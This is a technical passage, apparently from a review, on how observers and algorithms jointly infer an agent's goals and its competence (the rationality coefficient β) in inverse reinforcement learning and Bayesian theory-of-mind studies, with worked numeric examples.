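None of these models estimates how competent a particular alien is. The researchers chose one β for each model in each experiment, to match the observers' ratings across all the clips. Each model therefore used the same β for an alien that wandered about as for one that went straight to its goal. A detour could change the goal a model inferred, but not how reliable the alien was assumed to be.

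The experiments couldn't have checked such an estimate either. Baker and colleagues made the paths in Experiment 1 by picking a destination and, where the wall had a gap, a route around the wall or through the gap. They didn't generate the paths with a planner whose β was known, so there was no true noise level to check an observer's estimate against. They also didn't ask people how well the aliens were moving. The high correlations show that the models resemble human observers, but not that either is accurate.

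Baker and colleagues also gave their models the penalty for each step and built in the assumption that every step succeeded. In the first two experiments, they specified that the final goal was one of three marked squares. They told participants that the figures were intelligent and, in the first two experiments, that the letters marked the figures' goals, but they did not tell them the penalties. They argue that people bring such assumptions to any scene of this kind, but say that future work should test these assumptions.

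Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum knew that an observer may be unsure what kind of agent it is watching. They ended the first paper, on the mouse, by naming "multiple agent types (e.g. rational, irrational, random, etc.)" as a challenge for later models. In the 2009 paper they describe work in progress on a model with two levels. The upper level classifies a moving thing as an intentional agent, an animal moving without a purpose or an inanimate object, and the lower level infers its goal if it has one. An observer using this model could conclude that a figure has no goal, but couldn't tell a careful agent from a careless one unless the upper level also included different values of β.

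Baker and colleagues leave open where an observer's standard of competence comes from. People may have a theory of behaviour in which agents are roughly rational, or they may simulate the agent with their own planning abilities, and so assume that it plans about as well as they do. Baker and colleagues say their models fit either view. They propose to test which is right by measuring how observers themselves move in a maze and checking whether this predicts how they interpret others. If people simulate, two observers with different abilities could watch the same path and infer different goals.

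### Helping, hindering and avoiding

The group soon applied the method to goals that concern other agents. In *Theory-based Social Goal Inference*, Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum asked 20 people to judge whether each of two moving dots was approaching or avoiding the other. Moving a gap in a wall changed people's judgments even when the dots' movements stayed the same. If a dot moved past an exit towards the other dot, people thought it was approaching. Without that exit, they were unsure, because the dot might have been heading for the only way out. A model in which the dots plan ahead captured this change, but one based only on whether they were getting closer did not. The researchers still set β in advance, with a default of 1.

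In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues modelled an agent that wants another agent to succeed or fail. A helper's reward rises as the other agent's reward rises, while a hinderer's falls. In one clip, a large agent moves a boulder out of a small agent's way and then pushes the small agent onto a flower. Twenty people judged the large agent's goal in 96 clips. The planning model correlated with their judgments at 0.83, compared with 0.77 for a model based on ten visual cues such as distance and speed.

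This model allows for uncertainty about rewards, including how much the large agent cares about the small one, but β is always 2. So if a helper keeps leaving the boulder where it is, the model has to treat this mainly as evidence about how much the helper cares. The small agents' moves also failed about 40% of the time, but the researchers built this weakness into the set-up, so the model did not have to infer it.

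### Beliefs as well as desires

The 2009 models did not allow for false beliefs. *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, a conference paper by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), set out a way to infer beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), reported the fullest test of this approach.

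Their main example is a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes visit his university, but there are only two parking spaces. From his office, he can see the Korean truck in the nearer space, while a building hides the other. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, even though that truck never appears in the scene. An observer who assumed the student knew where all the trucks were would have to treat his walk around the building as a mistake.

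The model describes the student as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is an MDP in which the agent can't see the whole state, so it assigns probabilities to the possibilities and updates them as it looks around. For a single action, the observer's inference is

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation).

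The earlier factors cover what the student would see from where he stands, how he would revise his beliefs after seeing it, and what he would then do. The last factor is the prior. In the model, the student notices whatever is in his line of sight, revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans well, though the Boltzmann rule allows for some worse choices.

An observer has to infer beliefs and desires together because a stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief, and vice versa. Suppose the walk around the building adds eight steps at a penalty of 1 each, whatever the student finds there. The walk is worth making if the chance of finding the Mexican truck, multiplied by how much he prefers it to the Korean one, is more than 8. If he thinks the chance is 80%, a preference of just over 10 is enough. If he thinks it is 20%, he must prefer it by more than 40. An observer who sees him set off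 can't tell whether he thinks the truck is likely to be there or just wants it very much, unless the observer has some prior idea of what people expect and want.

In the paper's first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in scenarios of this kind. In the second, 176 people saw only the agent's path and had to work out where three food carts were. The researchers told them the agent's order of preference and that either of its two favourite carts might be closed. Each person made 114 judgments, rating six possible arrangements of the carts for each of 19 paths.

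Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. "TrueBelief" assumes the agent already knows where everything is, "NoCost" removes the penalty for walking, and "MotionHeuristic" predicts people's answers from the direction of movement, with weights fitted separately to each experiment. The table gives the models' correlations with people's judgments and the best-fitting β in the two experiments.

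| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 2.5, then 1.5 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 | 9.0, then 0.25 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 2.5, then 5.0 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 | none |

The full model did best overall, and removing either beliefs or costs also made its other inferences worse. Without costs, for example, a long walk to look behind the building no longer shows that the student badly wanted something there. But MotionHeuristic predicted beliefs about as well as the full model. The full model predicted desires well by distinguishing seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the nearer truck or checking the far space first. Within a type, its finer predictions about desires added nothing detectable. The cart experiment is stronger evidence for the full model, because the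 heuristic did much worse there even with 48 weights of its own.

The last column is another reason not to read β as people's estimate of competence. For TrueBelief, the best-fitting value was 9.0 in one experiment and 0.25 in the other, a 36-fold difference. People's opinion of the agents is unlikely to have changed that much. As in the 2009 mazes, β was chosen to bring each model's predictions as close as possible to the observers' answers.

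The 2017 model does infer one aspect of competence, whether an agent's beliefs are true. It can infer that the student's trip around the building was a sensible plan based on a false belief. It does not infer how noisy his choices are, how far ahead he plans or how much he minds walking. Every agent has the same β and the same small penalty per step, and the model cannot represent an agent that reasons badly from what it sees.

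The choice of scenarios also excluded such agents. Baker and colleagues generated 78 scenarios for the first experiment but analysed only 73, because the other five were "not consistent with an assumption of rational agency". Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how people explain rational behaviour, but it means the reported correlations omit the cases in which an observer might have decided that the agent was confused or careless.

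Baker and colleagues consider that people may be wrong to assume so much rationality. Walking towards food is an old and familiar problem that people may solve well, so an observer who expects efficiency will usually be right. The same expectation could mislead observers in settings where people plan badly. In support, they note that experiments in which people violate the rules of rational choice tend to surprise us. That suggests people expect others to be rational by default, but it doesn't show how readily they give up that expectation when a particular person keeps making mistakes.

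## How do models estimate a reward and a level of competence together?

Baker and colleagues gave every agent in their maze experiments the same β. To estimate how competent a particular agent is, an observer must treat β as another unknown and infer it and the goal from the same behaviour. Bayes' rule is enough to do this, but the approach is still unusual. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian IRL methods require their designers to choose β in advance, and lists estimating it from demonstrations as future work.

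### Ten steps along a street

For a reward function R and a rationality coefficient β, the joint posterior is

P(R,β | data) ∝ P(data | R,β) × P(R) × P(β).

The observer still uses the Boltzmann rule to calculate the likelihood, P(data | R,β), but now does so for every combination of R and β. Multiplying the two priors assumes that what agents want is independent of how careful they are.

Suppose a long street has A at one end and B at the other. A walker in the middle takes ten steps, seven towards A and three towards B. Each step carries a penalty of half a unit. A step in the wrong direction takes another step to undo, so it is worth 1 unit less than a step in the right direction. The observer thinks A and B equally likely, and thinks β equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. A step then goes towards the goal with probability 0.622 if β = 0.5 and 0.953 if β = 3. If the walker wants A and has a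 β of 0.5, the probability of its ten steps is

0.622⁷ × 0.378³ = 0.00195.

The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| Goal | β | Probability of the ten steps | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.00195 | 85.2% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.00026 | 11.5% |
| A | 3 | 0.00008 | 3.3% |
| B | 3 | practically 0 | practically 0% |

Adding the two rows for A gives P(A) = 0.885, and adding the two rows for the lower β gives P(β = 0.5) = 0.967. The walker probably wants A and is almost certainly careless.

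An observer who had fixed β at 3 would have put P(A) above 0.9999, and one who had fixed it at 0.5 would have put it at 0.881. The joint estimate is the average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each β after the ten steps. It is close to 0.881 because a walker with a β of 3 seldom takes three wrong steps out of ten.

Other splits of the ten steps change both estimates:

| Steps towards A | P(A) | P(β = 0.5) |
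|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 99.97% |
| 7 | 88.5% | 96.7% |
| 8 | 96.7% | 68.9% |
| 9 | 99.7% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 1.4% |

With an even split, the observer learns nothing about the goal but becomes nearly certain that the walker is careless. That conclusion assumes the walker wants either A or B.

The observer could also consider a third goal, C, in which the walker has a list of instructions that prescribes exactly the ten steps it took, and obeying each instruction is worth 1 unit more than disobeying it. With C and a β of 3, the probability of the ten steps is 0.953¹⁰ = 0.615, about 316 times as high as with A and a β of 0.5. If the observer thought A, B and C equally likely beforehand, P(C) is now 99.6%. Adding C raises the probability that β is 3 from 3% to 98%, so the walker now appears nearly flawless rather than careless.

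C fits so well because we wrote it after seeing the steps. The Bayesian Occam's razor applies to lists of instructions as it did to subgoals. There are 1,024 possible lists of ten steps in two directions, so if instructions of some kind are as likely as A before we see the steps, this particular list has 1/1,024 of A's prior. That again makes A with a β of 0.5 about three times as probable as C with a β of 3.

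When all 1,024 lists have equal prior probability, the probability of the observed steps, averaged over the lists, is 1/1,024 whatever β is. So an observer who was sure the walker had instructions, but had no idea which, would learn nothing from the ten steps about how well it followed them.

### Grids and samples

The street example has only four combinations of goal and β. With a few more, a program can still evaluate every combination on a grid. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* uses about ten values of β, each a fixed multiple of the one before. This grid is coarse, but it lets a robot update its estimate in real time.

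A grid becomes too large when R consists of many separate numbers. Ten values for each of six rewards and for β make ten million combinations. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), in which one agent learns the reward function from another's responses, uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm instead. In its basic form, the algorithm starts from a pair of R and β and proposes a small random change. If the new pair has a higher posterior probability, the algorithm moves there. If the new pair is a third as probable, it moves there a third of the time and otherwise stays where it is. After many steps, the share of time spent near each pair approximates that pair's posterior probability.

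The paper's prior on R also deals with the scale ambiguity by allowing only reward functions whose values are non-negative and add up to 1, so the rewards can't all be doubled. Without a fixed scale, the sampler would move between equivalent pairs of R and β, and the priors alone would determine how often it drew each one. The prior on β is exponential, so low values are the most probable but high ones are possible.

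If the observer knows the reward function, only β has to be estimated. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) estimates it for simulated demonstrators whose full policies are available. It chooses the β that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the Boltzmann policy, which is how much worse one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from the other. For a walker that wants A and goes towards it 70% of the time, the best β is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The demonstrators in the paper had systematic biases, so a Boltzmann policy with the best β still only approximated their behaviour.

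### Updating β while someone walks

A robot moving among people has to estimate β as they walk. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, the robot keeps a joint belief over the person's destination and β. After each movement, it multiplies the belief in each combination of destination and β by the probability of that movement under that combination. Between movements, it spreads the belief about β slightly more evenly across the possible values. Older movements therefore count for less, and the estimate of β can fall when a person starts behaving unexpectedly and rise again later.

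The estimate of β can fall quickly. Suppose the robot knows that the walker in the street wants A. A step away from A is 8 times as likely if β is 0.5 as if it is 3. A step towards A is only 1.5 times as likely if β is 3 as if it is 0.5, so it takes about five steps towards A to offset one step away.

To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. The quadcopter looked for routes with at most a 1% chance of collision. It either estimated β or used a fixed value of 0.05 or 10. When it knew where the person was going and nothing lay in the way, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the quadcopter didn't know about, the version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while both fixed versions came closer to the person.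 When people walked to two known destinations and then to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the version that estimated β was several seconds faster.

These results show that estimating β helped the quadcopter fly, but not that the estimates were accurate. They also don't show that estimating β works better than a well-chosen fixed value, because the two fixed values tested were extremes that differed by a factor of 200.

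The researchers prefer to call β "model confidence", and a later paper, *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), moves further from the idea of competence. Its method also updates β after each action, but the designers choose the low value of β to cover the range of human movements they want the robot to guard against. That low value is a safety margin and would make little sense as a measure of the person's skill.

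### When the right goal is missing

Bobu and colleagues apply the same kind of joint belief to a person teaching a robot arm. When the robot's model didn't include the person's goal, the estimated β fell to the bottom of its range. Similarly, the walker in the street looked careless while the list of goals left out its instructions.

A low β also limits the harm from a missing goal, because it makes the robot learn less from what it sees. If A and B start out equally probable, seven steps towards A and three towards B make A exp(4β) times as probable as B. With a β of 3, that is a factor of about 160,000. With a β of 0.05, the factor is only 1.2, and P(A) rises from 50% to 55%. A robot with β fixed at 3 will therefore become nearly certain of one of its wrong goals, while a robot that can lower β will remain unsure between them.

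The robot can also use a low β as a signal to change its model. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning* suggests updating other parts of the model, such as the estimate of what the person wants, when confidence falls. Bobu and colleagues are wary of adding goals whenever new data arrive, because the robot could overfit its most recent observations. They would rather the robot recognise that it doesn't understand and ask for help.

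With a long list, this signal may take a while to appear, because the robot detects a problem only after it has seen enough different demonstrations that no single goal fits them all. Bobu and colleagues say more work is needed on how to ask people for suitably varied input.

### One level of competence for each person

An observer who watches several people attempt the same task can compare them. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone learning chess from many games, who knows who played each game but not how strong the players are. The paper's method, ILEED, jointly estimates how to play and how well each person plays.

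ILEED doesn't infer a reward function. It assumes that there is one best policy, π*, and that demonstrator i follows it with probability ρᵢ and otherwise chooses at random among the n available actions:

P(a|s) = ρᵢ × π*(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ)/n.

The expertise level ρ measures competence as how little noise there is in a person's choices, from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the best policy. ILEED searches for the policy π* and the values of ρ that together make the demonstrations most probable. People whose choices fit the shared policy get a high ρ, and their choices then count for more in estimating that policy.

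Even with data from several people, a model can estimate their relative competence but not their absolute competence. Suppose a chess position offers two moves, and Ann plays the first 90% of the time while Ben plays it 70% of the time. If the best policy plays the first move 90% of the time, Ann has a ρ of 1 and Ben has 0.5. If the best policy always plays that move, Ann has 0.8 and Ben has 0.4. Ann's ρ is twice Ben's in both cases, but we can't tell from their games whether she plays perfectly.

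Beliaev and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can disappear if the observer knows which skills each situation requires and some situations share skills. Lowering everyone's ρ in one situation then also changes it in situations that share those skills, where the new values may not fit the observed behaviour. In practice, ILEED has to learn from the same data which skills each situation requires.

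In one test, ten simulated demonstrators tried to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding moving obstacles. One followed a trained policy 99% of the time, and the other nine followed it only 1% of the time. ILEED scored 0.91 out of 1, while behavioural cloning, which copies all demonstrators equally, scored 0.18. With the same mix of demonstrators in a task that involved finding a key and unlocking a door, ILEED scored 0.57 and behavioural cloning 0.15, but GAIL, which can also train by interacting with the environment, scored 0.96.

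ILEED's gains were smaller with demonstrations from real people. Six operators of varying skill had guided a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of their demonstrations, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the best rival imitation method. With all six operators' demonstrations, both methods succeeded 78% of the time.

The chess test is more informative about competence because players have ratings, an independent standard that the maze experiments lacked. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames with only kings and pawns from about ten million online games, and divided the players into five groups by rating. ILEED was given the group that made each move but not the ratings. From the weakest group to the strongest, it estimated ρ at 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. These estimates rank the groups correctly, though the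 top two are almost level. ILEED did this without learning to play well itself. Its policy lost the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move, compared with 4.00 for cloning and 12.30 for random moves.

A single ρ per person can't describe someone who is good at one task and bad at another. In a further test, each of three simulated demonstrators was expert at one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. With a separate ρ for each situation, ILEED combined their strengths and scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When the demonstrators acted well half the time outside their speciality, ILEED no longer beat the best of them, scoring 0.86 against 0.90.

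*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) extends the approach to rewards. In its method, IRLEED, everyone shares a true reward function R, but each person acts on a distorted version of it, R + dᵢ, with their own rationality coefficient βᵢ. The distortion dᵢ represents a consistent error about what is worth pursuing, and βᵢ represents the noise in the person's choices. When updating R, the method gives more weight to people with a higher βᵢ.

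Behaviour depends only on the product βᵢ(R + dᵢ), so many combinations of βᵢ, R and dᵢ fit equally well. R could even be zero, with each person's "distortion" dᵢ explaining everything they do. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large distortions, which pushes whatever people have in common into R. Suppose Ann behaves as if reaching a certain corner is worth 5, Ben behaves as if it is worth 3, and both have a β of 1. If the penalty grows with the square of each distortion, it is smallest when the true value is set to 4, with Ann overestimating by 1 and Ben underestimating by 1. Perhaps neither has made a mistake and Ann simply likes the corner more, but IRLEED treats such differences in taste as errors because it assumes that everyone ought to want the same thing.

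This assumption was true by design in the simulations. In a grid world with 121 combinations of noise and distortion, policies learned with IRLEED performed 30.3% better on average than those learned with maximum-entropy IRL. On two Atari games, with demonstrations from a trained program and from skilled human players, IRLEED scored 17% higher than a similar method that ignored differences in expertise, and 41% higher than ILEED. Most of Beliaev and Pedarsani's evidence is about how well the policies perform. They examined the recovered rewards only in the grid world, and they do not guarantee that IRLEED finds the true reward.

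### A separate β for each feature

People can also be careful about one part of a task and careless about another. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so its distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have been too busy keeping the cup upright to show it.

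Their model gives each feature of the task its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(path)),

where φᵢ measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, and θᵢ is how much the person wants it. This describes people more realistically but makes the ambiguity worse. With a single β, the observer loses only the overall scale of someone's wants. With a separate β for each feature, behaviour reveals only the products βᵢθᵢ, so the observer can't compare the wants with each other either. The laptop could matter twice as much as the table and get half the attention. If βᵢ is zero, any value of θᵢ fits.

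Merker and colleagues therefore don't try to infer every β and θ from the original demonstrations. Their method, called ASQ, looks for features that the person may have neglected, and then asks about them:

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Someone who is keeping a cup upright will hold it at nearly the same angle every time, so high variation suggests a lack of attention or interest.
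2. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who did or didn't pursue the feature, and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task.
3. It names the neglected features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.
4. It estimates θ from both sets of demonstrations. In the original set, it gives the neglected features a low β and the others a high one, and in the new set it does the reverse.

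The high and low values of β come from tuning on simulated data, so the robot infers which features lacked attention but not how much attention each one received.

In simulations with four relevant features, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one of them and could ask for up to five more. ASQ usually recovered the reward better than asking about features at random. There was less room for improvement when the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to keep the cup low anyway.

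Twelve people then guided a real robot arm. Before some of their demonstrations, the robot named the neglected feature. Before others, it showed them its current behaviour or gave no guidance. On a scale where the full range of rewards is 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, and became worse by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two conditions. This difference was statistically significant, but most of it came from the weights in step 4. Without them, the reward also became worse when the robot named the feature, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weights in every condition, the differences were no longer significant. They had also expected naming the feature to reduce mental effort and to be people's favourite condition, but found no significant evidence of either.

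The study doesn't test whether the robot can tell indifference from inattention. Merker and colleagues told participants beforehand that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop. The robot also named the right feature every time, so the study tested the question and the weights but not the method for detecting neglect.

### Has the agent a goal at all?

All these models assume that the agent has a goal. If it has none, they can only infer a goal that it pursues badly. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) allow for this case by calculating the probability that a moving object is an agent with a goal rather than a "device" that reacts to its surroundings by fixed rules. Baker and colleagues had planned a similar classification in 2009.

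The agents in this model are ε-greedy; they choose a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise choose one of the rest at random. Like β, ε measures how noisy an agent's choices are. But multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best action unchanged, so an ε-greedy agent with the same ε behaves as before. An observer can therefore estimate ε, unlike β, without fixing the scale of the rewards.

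An ε-greedy agent's behaviour doesn't show how strongly it prefers one action to another. With an ε of 0.1, it chooses at random one time in ten, whether a mistake would add a single step to its route or drop it off a cliff. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose, so the frequency of each mistake is evidence of how strongly it prefers the better action.

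Because ε has such a simple role, Orseau and colleagues can average over all its possible values exactly, with no need for a grid. Suppose T is the number of moves and m is the number that were best for a certain goal. If every ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the averaging gives

∫ (1 − ε)ᵐ ε^(T−m) dε = 1 / ((T + 1) × C(T,m)),

where C(T,m) is the number of ways to choose m moves out of T. The full likelihood also divides by the number of equally good actions at each best move, and by the number of inferior ones at each mistake.

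For the ten steps in the street, the formula gives the same value, 1/1,320, for A and B, because C(10,7) and C(10,3) are both 120. A walker that wants B and errs 70% of the time behaves exactly like one that wants A and errs 30% of the time. This ambiguity of sign arises again because the prior allows agents that usually do the opposite of what they want. If the observer rules out any ε above a half, P(A) becomes 0.887, close to the Boltzmann answer of 0.885. On a grid with four directions, the ambiguity mostly disappears, because an agent that avoids the best direction spreads its moves over the three others and so seldom looks as if it is heading for another goal.

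Orseau and colleagues used such a grid, with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. Each move of a device depends on what is directly in front of it and which way it last moved, with some randomness. The prior probability that a path came from an agent was one half. For some of the paths, the table shows the negative logarithm of the path's probability under each description. A lower value means that the description explains the path better.

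| Path | Device | Agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The object that took nearly twice as many steps as necessary still counts as an agent, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and no simple reaction would have led the object there. The object that ran in circles was entirely predictable, but assuming that it wanted a balloon did not help to predict it. An observer who considered only goals would have had to conclude that it wanted a balloon and was very bad at reaching one.

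As in the mazes, the result depends on which goals the observer allows. One object headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. When the model allowed agents to change goals, an agent explained this path much better than a device did (30.3 against 64.5, where lower is better). When each agent had to keep a single goal, the agent's score rose to 92.1, and the device became the better explanation. The result for the object running in circles also depends on the allowed goals, since Orseau and colleagues' list contained only the four balloons.

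## What evidence can separate reward from competence?

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, behaviour depends only on the product βR, so an observer who wants to know β and R separately needs more than a record of choices. Knowing what one option is worth helps. Watching other people with the same wants, moving the agent to a new environment, or timing its decisions may also help. These kinds of evidence settle different parts of the problem and depend on different assumptions.

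### Fixing a unit

In a choice between two options, the Boltzmann rule makes the log-odds equal to β times the gap in value:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β × gap.

Ben takes a window seat 73% of the time, so his log-odds of choosing the window are about 1. Suppose the airline pays passengers to sit on the aisle, and at £2 Ben takes each seat half the time. The window seat is then worth £2 more to him than the aisle seat, and his β is 0.5 per pound.

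Ann takes the window seat 95% of the time, so her log-odds of choosing it are about 3. If £2 also leaves her undecided, she values the seat as much as Ben does, but her β is 1.5, three times his. If it takes £6 to leave her undecided, her β is 0.5, like Ben's, and she values the seat three times as much.

The payment separates the two explanations because the observer knows how large it is. The penalty of 1 per step served the same purpose in the ring. But the observer knows the size only in pounds or steps, not in how much it matters to the agent. If Ann is rich and a pound is worth a third as much to her as to Ben, her £6 seat means no more to her than his £2 seat does to him, and she is the more careful chooser after all. The method also assumes that the payment does not change β, although people may take more care when money is at stake.

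Sometimes the whole reward function is known from an outside fact, and behaviour can then reveal some other kind of competence. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players, whose reward can reasonably be set at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, an observer can infer from where they serve how they think each serve affects their chance of winning. The observer could then compare these beliefs with the players' results.

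If nobody knows any of the rewards, researchers can still choose a scale by convention. Virk and colleagues do this for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume that both players follow the Boltzmann rule with the same β, each responding to how the other plays. The payoff is a weighted sum of known features, and the observer has to find the weights, θ. For any two of a player's actions, a and a′,

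ln(P(a)/P(a′)) = β × θ · (expected features of a − expected features of a′).

The signs reverse for the player who wants a low payoff. The observer can calculate everything in this equation except β and θ from the frequency of each action. Each pair of actions adds another equation, and the method finds the product βθ that best fits them all.

Suppose there are two features and the best fit for βθ is (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If θ has a length of 1 by convention, β is 0.5 and θ is (0.6, 0.8). If θ has a length of 5, β is 0.1 and θ is (3, 4). In both cases, the second feature's weight is a third larger than the first's.

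Virk and colleagues prove that once the length of θ is fixed, the equilibrium determines β and θ uniquely if and only if two conditions hold. First, the equations must contain enough independent information to determine every weight. Otherwise, the method returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Second, the players must not choose all their actions equally often, because the best fit would then be zero, which has no direction.

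The test used random games with ten actions per player, five features and 10,000 observations. The true β was 0.5 and the true θ had a length of 1. The table shows the average distance between the estimated and true θ for the method, which estimated β, and for a standard method, which was given a value for β.

| β | Error in θ |
|---|---|
| Estimated | 0.124 |
| Set to 0.5, the true value | 0.140 |
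| Set to 1 | 0.503 |
| Set to 0.25 | 1.045 |

The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. An observer who doubles β has to halve θ, which moves θ by 0.5, and one who halves β has to double θ, which moves θ by 1. Estimating β worked slightly better than knowing it, but only that method was given the length of θ. It therefore replaces one piece of outside knowledge with another. If the length of θ is only a convention, the estimated β is also only a convention.

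### Comparing people with the same wants

Without the airline's payments, an observer can still compare Ann and Ben by assuming that the window seat is worth the same to both. Since their log-odds are about 3 and 1, Ann's β is then about three times Ben's. Their β values could be 3 and 1, or 0.3 and 0.1 if the seat is worth ten times as much. When several demonstrators share a reward function, an observer can infer only the ratios of their β values, much as ILEED could estimate only relative expertise.

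Observing only one kind of choice can't test the assumption that Ann and Ben want the seat equally. We can partly test it by observing several kinds, because if Ann and Ben differ only in β, all of her log-odds are the same multiple of his. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere turned this into a statistical method in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (1993). Economists call the Boltzmann rule a multinomial logit model when it is applied to choices among several options, and the model's coefficients estimate β times how much people want things.

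Suppose researchers estimate these coefficients for two groups of train passengers. The last two columns show two possible results for the second group.

| Improvement | Group 1 | Group 2, case X | Group 2, case Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare £1 lower | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Journey ten minutes shorter | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guaranteed seat | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

In case X, all three coefficients are a third as large for the second group, so the groups may want the same things and differ only in β. Someone who compared the coefficients directly would miss this and conclude that the second group cares less about everything. Both groups would pay £1.50 for a guaranteed seat, since β cancels when we divide one coefficient by another. In case Y, the second group would pay £4.50, which no single difference in β can explain.

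Swait and Louviere's procedure fits a model to each group separately, then fits a joint model that assumes both groups want the same things and includes a single factor for their relative noise. If the joint model fits much worse, the groups want different things. If it doesn't, the researchers test whether the factor differs from 1. The procedure can detect differences in how much the groups care about one thing relative to another, but it can't distinguish a group that chooses three times as noisily from one that cares a third as much about fares, journey times and seats alike.

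*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not use β. Its method needs a limit, ε, on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best possible behaviour. This limit is declared in advance, not estimated. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's loss is at most ε. To give ε a meaning, it requires rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1.

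With two kinds of seat, we can call the reward for the window x and the reward for the aisle 1 − x. Ben takes the aisle 27% of the time. If he prefers the window, he loses 0.27 × (2x − 1) on average, and if he prefers the aisle, he loses 0.73 × (1 − 2x). Suppose his declared limit is 0.1 and Ann's is 0.03. The possible values of x are then:

| Demonstrator | Lowest x | Highest x |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.43 | 0.69 |
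| Ann | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Ann's choices rule out most of the values at which the aisle is better, because she would be losing too much by sitting at the window. Ben's choices limit how much better the window can be, because he takes the aisle so often that he would be losing more than 0.1 if the window were much better. A mediocre demonstrator can therefore add information that a better one doesn't, provided the observer knows how mediocre he is.

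Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible reward functions. According to Kim and colleagues, the set must shrink if the limit ε is smaller than the share of time the new demonstrator spends on new state–action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 20 pairs and the new one spends 40% of the time on others, an ε below 0.02 is enough.

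They also prove that the method can recover reward functions that make the ideal behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that behaviour. This requires every badly wrong reward function to be ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit. The limits work best for this when the demonstrators' actual losses are close to them. By contrast, fitting a maximum-entropy model that uses the same limits to set a β for each demonstrator can leave a persistent error. Such a model tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes.

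These guarantees assume that the declared limits are correct. If x is really 0.8, Ben loses 0.16 on average, and a declared limit of 0.1 rules out the true value. The method therefore needs outside knowledge of competence to learn about reward, and can't estimate both. It also can't rule out indifference (x = 0.5), however many demonstrators there are, because nobody loses anything by choosing between equally good seats.

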